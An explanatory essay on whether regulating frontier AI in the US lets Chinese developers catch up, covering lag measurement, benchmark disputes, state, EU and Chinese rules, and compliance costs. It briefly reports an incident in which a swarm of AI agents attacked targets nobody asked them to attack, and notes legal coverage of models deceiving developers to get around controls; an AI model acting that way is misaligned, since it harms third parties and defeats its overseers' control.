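# Does regulating frontier AI in one country help other countries catch up?

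## The question and the present gap between countries

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI systems. A developer may have to test a model before releasing it, publish a safety plan, wait a set time before using a new model to build the next one, or keep its computing power below a limit. Each of these checks takes time or money, or restricts what the developer can do. Countries mostly set checks individually, while developers compete internationally to build the best systems, so critics often object to new checks on the grounds that developers elsewhere will catch up. In 2026 that objection has mainly concerned the United States and China.

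The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. The country that has them is the leader, and a country that is behind and trying to reach them is a follower. The same terms apply to individual companies. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Catch-up means that the lag is shrinking. Overtaking means that the follower passes the leader, which is a much stronger outcome than catch-up, though people often conflate the two in public debate.

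Some of what followers know comes from the leader, so a check that slows American firms does not necessarily shorten the lag, as it would if Chinese developers worked in isolation. One route is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers who train on the responses of US models make faster and larger gains than they would alone, and that other Chinese developers can then distill from the first one's model. Distillation does not require access to the stronger model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Capability that reaches a follower by such routes without full payment is a spillover. A leader that slows down produces less to spill over, so a check on the leader may slow the follower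 as well.

### Two opposed claims

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views.

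Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, took the other side. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reported Johnson's warning on CNN that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development. Two days later, Johnson told reporters that a moratorium was out of the question "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The first claim is much broader, since a moratorium stops development, while regulation also includes measures that may barely slow it, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with his warnings, because a voluntary slowdown would use up the same lead as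 a compulsory one.

Leavy (2026) makes the same case at more length in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, which distinguishes two ways to win. One is to build the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and the other is to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage both, and that China already leads in open-weight models. The first is about adoption, and a country may have the most downloaded models while its capabilities are still well behind the frontier.

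The opposing claim comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposed several ways for Washington to pace American companies and argued that doing so "would also slow down China", because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from and worse algorithms and models to steal. The essay *America First* takes up the same idea more tentatively. To help settle the question, it proposes measuring how much of each non-US release derives from the public capabilities of US models. If the share is large, the essay suggests, American action alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement. It concedes that this is speculation with little evidence.

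These claims conflict less than they seem to. Johnson's is about the size of the lead, while the AI Futures Project's is about the speed of the follower. Suppose a check slows American progress by ten units a year and, by reducing spillovers, slows Chinese progress by four. China has slowed, but the American lead still loses six units a year relative to what it would have been without the check. The lead holds only if China slows by as much as the United States does.

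AI Futures Project accepts that, on a naive view, slowing AI development sharply at an early stage would reduce the US lead and leave less of it to use later. But it argues that American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so racing ahead might hand China the results almost at once. Working on security while models are less capable could therefore produce a larger lead later. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to dominance.

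AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down voluntarily, out of its own interest in safety. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, found no sign of this by late July. Amodei has called the possibility that China refuses the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal. Chinese commentators have doubted that anyone will slow down. Qi (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who regards the American talk of slowing down as pressure on China from firms that don't intend to slow down themselves. Amodei did pair the call to slow down with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would slow China directly.

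### Counting the gap in months

A government that plans to slow down and then speed up again when the follower gets close needs to know how close the follower is. Analysts measure the gap in time, in test scores, or by how fast each side is progressing and with what resources.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured in days the gap between open-weight models and proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Raschka used the Progress Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or exceeded its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot,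 with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it had grown to 93 days by December 3, though neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops, so a figure taken on release day understates how far behind the follower usually is. The open-weight lag is also different from the lag between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's lag can stand for China's only because Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the highest-ranked Chinese model of any kind on Artificial Analysis's main table.

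Over a longer period the lag has been larger. In data running to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks in July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba; in 2022 some experts had put it at three years or more. "Weeks" probably understated the gap, since Raschka's method puts Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind when its weights became public. In August, AI Futures Project estimated the "raw capabilities lead" at four to eight months.

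### Why test scores disagree

Artificial Analysis's better-known score, the Intelligence Index, combines results from a set of tests that the company revises as models improve. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the top three models were within three points of each other, with Claude Fable 5 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test because the best models all scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. The company also added harder office tasks and gave more weight to private questions, which developers cannot train their models to answer. After a further revision that month, Claude Fable 5 scored 50 and Kimi K3 scored 44, so the gap between them had doubled from three points to six.

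A larger revision, version 5 of the index, followed at the end of October. It combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world under the previous version to twelfth by early December, when no Chinese model was in the top ten.

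| Index and date | Best US score | Best Chinese open-weight score | Gap in points | Gap as share of US score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 | 5% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index v4.3, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 | 17% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.2, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 | 28% | 祁 |
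| Progress Index, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 31 | 8% | Raschka |

Part of Kimi's fall comes from new models that American companies released after the tests changed, including Claude Fable 5.2. But the last two rows compare the same pair of models within days of each other, and the gap is 28% on one scale and 8% on the other. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they reward long stretches of independent coding and hard scientific work, where older benchmarks had hidden a real difference. That is plausible, since strong models all get similar scores on a saturated test. But Raschka (2026) points out, in notes on the index, that the version 5 tests are mainly English text tasks, and that scores from different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

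Similar caution applies to the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, a March 2026 figure from Stanford University's AI Index that both sides of the debate have quoted. Hajdari gives the underlying difference as 39 points, which implies a top score of roughly 1,450. The same 39 points would be a different percentage if the scale's zero were set elsewhere.

### Speed, compute and unreleased models

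The gap in months can also change while the gap in scores stays the same, if the frontier speeds up or slows down. When the leader improves twice as fast, the same gap in capability equals half as many months. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly double the earlier rate since October 2025. If the whole frontier had sped up that much, a seven-month lag would have shrunk to under four months without the follower closing any of the gap in capability. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but it is a reason not to treat the fall from Epoch AI's average to Raschka's 93 days as proof of catch-up.

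Some analysts therefore prefer to compare compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models, because it affects how fast a country can progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the American advantage in compute is about nine to one, and that a leading US company may do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart at equal capability. A country can be three months behind on scores, which measure its current capability, and much further behind in compute and research speed.

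All the scores so far describe models that outsiders can test. They do not cover unreleased models that developers use internally, above all for AI research. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese firms have published many of their most capable systems, while American firms have kept their strongest ones private. Raschka has the same reservation about the 93 days, since companies may have reached the scores earlier with models they did not release.

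### Looking back and looking forward

A lag can also be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. Raschka's 93 days and AI Futures Project's four to eight months are both backward-looking. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If the capability gap is *g* and the leader and follower advance at steady speeds *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>F</sub>, the backward-looking lag is *g*/*v*<sub>L</sub> and the forward-looking lag is *g*/*v*<sub>F</sub>. The two lags are equal only when both sides advance at the same speed.

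For a government considering a halt, the relevant figure is how long a rival would then take to catch up, which may be longer than the rival's current lag. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped, China would take about a year to catch up, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China is now where the United States was four to eight months ago, a year implies that, without new American work to draw on, it would move at between one third and two thirds of the recent American pace. If China had been keeping pace before the halt, it would therefore slow by between one third and two thirds as much as the United States. That is a large effect, but China would still catch up.

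AI Futures Project gives the one-year figure as an estimate, without a calculation behind it. The figure applies to a full stop, so it may not carry over to milder checks. After a halt, Chinese developers could keep distilling from American models already on the market, while under pacing they would also get new ones, but more slowly. The group's earlier forecast, *Why America Wins*, described a different scenario, in which the American frontier keeps moving and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

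When the leader slows without stopping, whether a follower has caught up at all can depend on whether the gap is measured in time or in capability. For example, if a follower only copies the leader, always six months late, and the leader halves its speed, the follower stays six months behind. After those six months, however, the capability gap is half as large as it was.

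## Which developers the rules reach

In late 2026, AI developers in both the United States and China faced binding rules. People who expect regulation to help China catch up usually assume that only the leaders face checks, which was only partly true. Leading American developers had some binding duties, mostly to publish and report, and several of their strongest models may have fallen outside even those. Chinese developers had no comparable legal duties on catastrophic risk, but they had to register public chatbots with the state and pass a security review before launch, which California and New York do not require.

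The main measures are below. Compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
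| New York RAISE Act | Law, from January 1, 2027 | Same two lines as California | Register, publish a framework, report incidents faster |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, applying since August 2025 | All such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |
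| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Models that pass a secret threshold of hacking ability | Give the government up to 30 days' early access |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Proposed | Models above a compute threshold | Pass outside tests or risk a government block |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Proposed; Anthropic has adopted the first step | Frontier companies | Admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate on pace |
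| Amodei, November 2026 | Proposed | Frontier developers | Add speed limits and pacing to testing and audits |

### State and European law

SB 53 defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

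Most of the duties fall on large developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally.

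Smaller frontier developers have much less to do. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't require developers of either size to get permission to train or release a model, and it doesn't set its own safety standard. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces risks and then do what it described, so the law's strictness depends largely on what the company chose to write.

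New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The state attorney general nevertheless set up a unit in November to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

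Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit lets an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. California mostly leaves that check to the company and its whistleblowers.

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers below the threshold still have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions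 for open-source releases. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European developers are behind the leaders, but they face broader duties at home than California places on those leaders.

### Federal checks without a statute

The federal checks of 2026 have come from the White House. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 (*Artificial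 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported that agencies finished the testing framework in August but kept it secret. The framework covers only closed, or proprietary, models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Trump's advisers had told companies they would not test open-weight models for now. This leaves out the kind of model Chinese developers mainly use to compete. It also suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had campaigned against early restrictions on open models.

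In practice, companies had less choice than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The company objected in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in statute. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, called this a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

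These interventions fit the critics' premise better than any of the statutes do, because they affected leading American developers and Chinese firms faced no equivalent. But the order to Anthropic was an export control. Anthropic lost customers, but the order also kept its strongest models away from foreign developers who might have learned from them.

In September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a general agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no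 legal requirements, though its text acknowledges that legislators might later write the measures into law.

### What Amodei has proposed

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had backed in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. He proposed binding rules that would require independent testing of every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how aviation regulators treat aircraft.

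In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

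*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. One such limit would be a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which states could exceed.

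Speed limits and pacing would restrict how fast a leader may advance, which is the situation the critics describe, but both are still only proposals. The laws already in force mainly require a leader to document and report what it does.

### Three kinds of threshold

Some rules are meant to spare developers behind the leaders. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Whether a rule spares these companies depends on what its threshold measures.

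A compute threshold is based on an input that developers can estimate before they start training, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. The threshold tends to cover leaders first, because they usually have more computing power. But a fixed threshold exempts followers only for a while. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year in both countries, and a follower's runs are a ninth the size of the leader's, the follower crosses the threshold about 19 months after the leader. From then on both have the same duties, if the law applies to the follower.

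A developer's revenue is only loosely related to how capable its models are. A start-up with little revenue may escape SB 53's heavier duties even if it builds a very capable model, while a large company's laboratory has its parent's revenue counted too, because the law includes affiliates. Alibaba is far above the $500 million threshold however well its models perform, but an independent Chinese laboratory with a better model might fall below it.

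A capability threshold, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, is based on what a model can do, so it can cover an efficient developer that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer can't be sure whether a model crosses the threshold until the model is built, and the order's threshold is classified. The EU uses both compute and capability, since the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

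The effect also depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises with the frontier. If it is fixed, followers eventually face the same duty at the same level of capability or compute, so the leader's disadvantage is partly that it faces the duty earlier. If legislators raise the threshold as leaders advance, followers may never reach it. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year so that "frontier model" continues to mean a model at the frontier.

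Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure for pacing AI development. Companies would agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

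### When the leader is below the line

A compute threshold can miss many of a leading developer's models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

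A model trained with less compute than the threshold is not a frontier model under California law, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter in the same discussion noted that Kaplan said only "most", so Mythos and Fable could have used more compute. But SB 53's framework and transparency reports apply to a company's frontier models, so Anthropic could be subject to the law while many of its models were not.

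If a leader needs less computing power than a follower to get the same result, a computing threshold may cover the follower's weaker model but miss the leader's stronger one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Anthropic has recommended since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its peers.

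Lowering the compute threshold helps only temporarily. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then in about two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the computing power. Legislators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would cover more developers whose models were well behind the frontier.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone had left the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have made the incident reportable, because SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and Amodei wrote that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls,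 but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates another gap. California's definition counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later training the developer adds, but it does not mention the compute that went into the stronger model. A follower can therefore gain capability from a leader's model without adding the leader's compute to its own total.

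### Foreign developers and downloaded models

The rules matter for the race with China only if they reach Chinese developers. As written, some do. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a sufficiently large model, with no condition about where that person is based. The EU AI Act explicitly covers companies outside Europe that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and generally requires them to appoint a representative there. A Chinese company that sells a large enough model to European customers has the same duties as an American one.

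A regulator has some leverage over a foreign company that sells subscriptions or access to its servers. It can fine the company's local business, and in Europe the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The company might leave rather than comply, but it would then lose its customers there. Establishing that a foreign model is above a compute threshold is harder, because even American laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

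Open-weight models are much harder to police. A Chinese developer can publish a model's weights without an office or paying customers in the regulated country, and companies there can download the weights and run them on their own machines. A regulator may still fine the developer, if it can collect the money, or place duties on hosting sites and companies that offer the model to others, but it can't recall the downloaded copies. The EU's open-source exemptions do not remove the duties for models with systemic risk, so enforcement is a bigger difficulty than the wording of the law.

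The American federal measures do not try to cover foreign developers. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, and the testing framework excludes open-weight models. Chinese developers could therefore compete with American companies in a market where only the American companies had given Washington early access to their models. State laws treat American and foreign developers more equally in principle, but they probably won't be enforced more equally.

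### China's own rules

Chinese developers face checks at home. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, providers must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their public services could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers the major chatbots, and regulators have treated the process much like licensing before launch.

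A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the review involves. Providers assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. They also maintain a set of questions that the model must refuse at least 95% of the time. The risks it covers include discrimination, infringements of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". This is very different from testing whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control, but it still takes developers' time and restricts what they can release.

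The Interim Measures exempt research and development when the company does not offer the resulting product to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a new model and use it internally without going through the review. California's law, by contrast, covers the catastrophic risks of internal use. China's checks are stricter than California's at public launch but weaker before it.

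Labelling rules followed in September 2025, requiring providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people and to embed information about its origin in the file. The rules apply to products and platforms, so they probably have little effect on how quickly a laboratory improves its best model.

China's measures on frontier risks have been mostly voluntary. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but only as guidance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published their own framework in July 2025, with danger thresholds much like those in American companies' safety policies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no test that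 a frontier model has to pass.

Chinese developers sometimes restrict themselves. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Removing the material from training makes particular sense for a model with public weights, because users can strip out safeguards that a developer adds later. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement.

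### Why rules spread, and why they might not

A follower's government could copy the leader's rules, which would narrow the difference in burden. The political scientist David Vogel described one way this happens in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. Once companies had paid to meet the stricter rules, they had less reason to oppose them elsewhere, and sometimes a reason to support them, since the rules would burden competitors that had not yet adapted. Vogel called this tightening of standards the California effect.

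In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained how rules can spread even when no other government copies them. Companies that want access to a large, strictly regulated market may follow its rules worldwide if making separate versions of a product would cost too much. Whether AI developers would do this depends on what the rule requires. A developer that has to remove dangerous knowledge during training is unlikely to train a second model for less regulated countries. But it can easily file an incident report only in California, or release a model abroad while waiting for approval at home.

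American states are already copying one another's AI laws. New York's definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's wording on deaths and injuries almost exactly. OpenAI has tried to make use of this process. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants several states to pass similar laws so that Congress could adopt the resulting standard nationwide, 高 reported, which would leave OpenAI with one set of rules instead of many. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong as they are.

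It is less clear that this would work on China. A Chinese company with many paying customers in Europe or California would have a reason to follow their rules, and perhaps to favor similar ones at home. A company that mainly publishes model weights would have less to lose by ignoring them. Beijing might also want to control dangerous AI for its own reasons, especially if an incident showed that Chinese companies could lose control of their models too.

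The Chinese government could instead leave its developers alone while American companies slow down. The United States followed a similar logic in 2025, when it was ahead. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration treated AI as a race, primarily with China, and thought a hands-off policy gave the best chance of winning. By mid-2026 the administration was arranging to test models before release, and its directive to Anthropic had taken two models off the market. It added these checks, despite its earlier view of the race, once it saw security risks at home. The Chinese government might change course for similar reasons.

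So far, the evidence from China is thin and mixed. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that Beijing wants to help write international rules, not simply avoid them. In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require developers in either country to test their models or slow down. The reaction to American talk of pacing has been cooler, at least in state media. An analyst quoted by the Global Times treated it as a way to put pressure on China.

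## How much each kind of check slows the leader

A check slows a frontier developer most if it holds up a step that later models depend on. Developers work on several steps at once. Researchers run experiments to find better methods, pretrain a model on large amounts of data and improve it with reinforcement learning. Staff then use the new model inside the company, increasingly to help build the next one, and at some point the company starts selling access to it. A check that delays sales of one model loses the company revenue, but one that reduces the number of experiments can delay every later model.

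| Check | Step it affects | Work that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly, since staff write the documents alongside other work | All of it |
| Testing before release | Sale to customers | Research, training and internal use |
| Waiting period before internal use | Use of the new model in research | Research with older models and, in most versions, training |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments, training and AI agents that do research | Smaller-scale research, sales to customers |
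| Full pause | All work that makes models more capable | Sales to customers, and safety research if the rules allow it |

### What compliance costs

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, discusses having companies disclose how they govern themselves. This would mostly take staff time, with some financial cost, and would expose companies to scrutiny, but it wouldn't require them to slow down or reveal what their models can do.

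*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the combined cost of disclosure and testing duties like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The tests include checking whether a model could hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests, and Alexander guessed that their annual budgets were $5 million and $15 million. He assumed the same work would cost companies $25 million because they pay higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

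People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested it would equal about 1% of training costs. Alexander added perhaps another 1% for independent audits and location checks on chips, which campaigners were likely to request next. If costs rose by 2%, an American lead of ten to one in compute would fall to about 9.8 to one. Alexander equates the tenfold lead with one to two years, so if compute grows at a steady rate, the loss would be three to six days.

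These percentages depend on what the $25 million is compared with. For a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, it would be 5% of revenue. Training runs may also cost much less than Alexander expected. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost a few hundred million dollars at most at ordinary chip rental prices. The tests could then cost a tenth as much as the run itself, but they would be a smaller share of the developer's whole research budget, because developers also spend heavily on experiments.

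Alexander also considers a case in which each check costs ten times his estimate and there are ten checks instead of one. Training costs would then double and the lead in compute would fall to five to one, a loss of roughly four to seven months by the same conversion. That is as large as most estimates of the present lag. But none of the duties in the essay comes close to costing a large developer 10%, unless it causes a long delay. One percent of a four-month development cycle is little more than a day, while a test that stops all work for a month causes a delay about 25 times as long.

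### One-off delays and slower progress

Suppose a developer completes a new generation of models every four months and the law requires a one-month test. If staff work on the next generation during the test, every model reaches customers one month late. The delay doesn't accumulate, because the developer still finishes a generation every four months.

Suppose a developer produces a new generation every four months, and each generation must pass a one-month test. If work on the next generation has to wait for the test, the cycle becomes five months. After two years, the developer has completed 4.8 generations instead of 6, which puts it 4.8 months behind where it would be without the rule. The delay keeps growing for as long as the rule applies. If a generation takes *T* months and the test takes *d* months, the developer loses a fraction *d*/(*T* + *d*) of its speed, here one fifth. A test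 of fixed length therefore takes a larger fraction of the developer's speed as development gets faster. With a new generation every two months, the same one-month test would slow the developer by a third.

One month is about a third of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured, or between an eighth and a quarter of the four to eight months that AI Futures Project estimated. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, the five-month cycle would erase a 93-day lead in about 15 months, a four-month lead in 20 months and an eight-month lead in 40.

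A test that delays only a model's release would also shrink the lead less than published figures for the lag would suggest. A one-month delay would cut Raschka's figure by a month, but the model would be just as far ahead as before inside the company. The 30 days of early government access in Executive Order 14409 probably have this kind of effect, because the order lets developers use their models internally.

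How much a rule on internal use slows the leader depends on which activities it delays. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test of 10 days at first, which might later rise to 90. During the test, staff could use the new version only for safety testing, but they could continue training it. The paper argues against also pausing training of the next version, because developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and because methods would keep improving during the pause, so the next model might be a larger jump.

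### Simulations of a waiting period

Amodei's proposed waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would affect only part of the development cycle. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much the new model would have helped.

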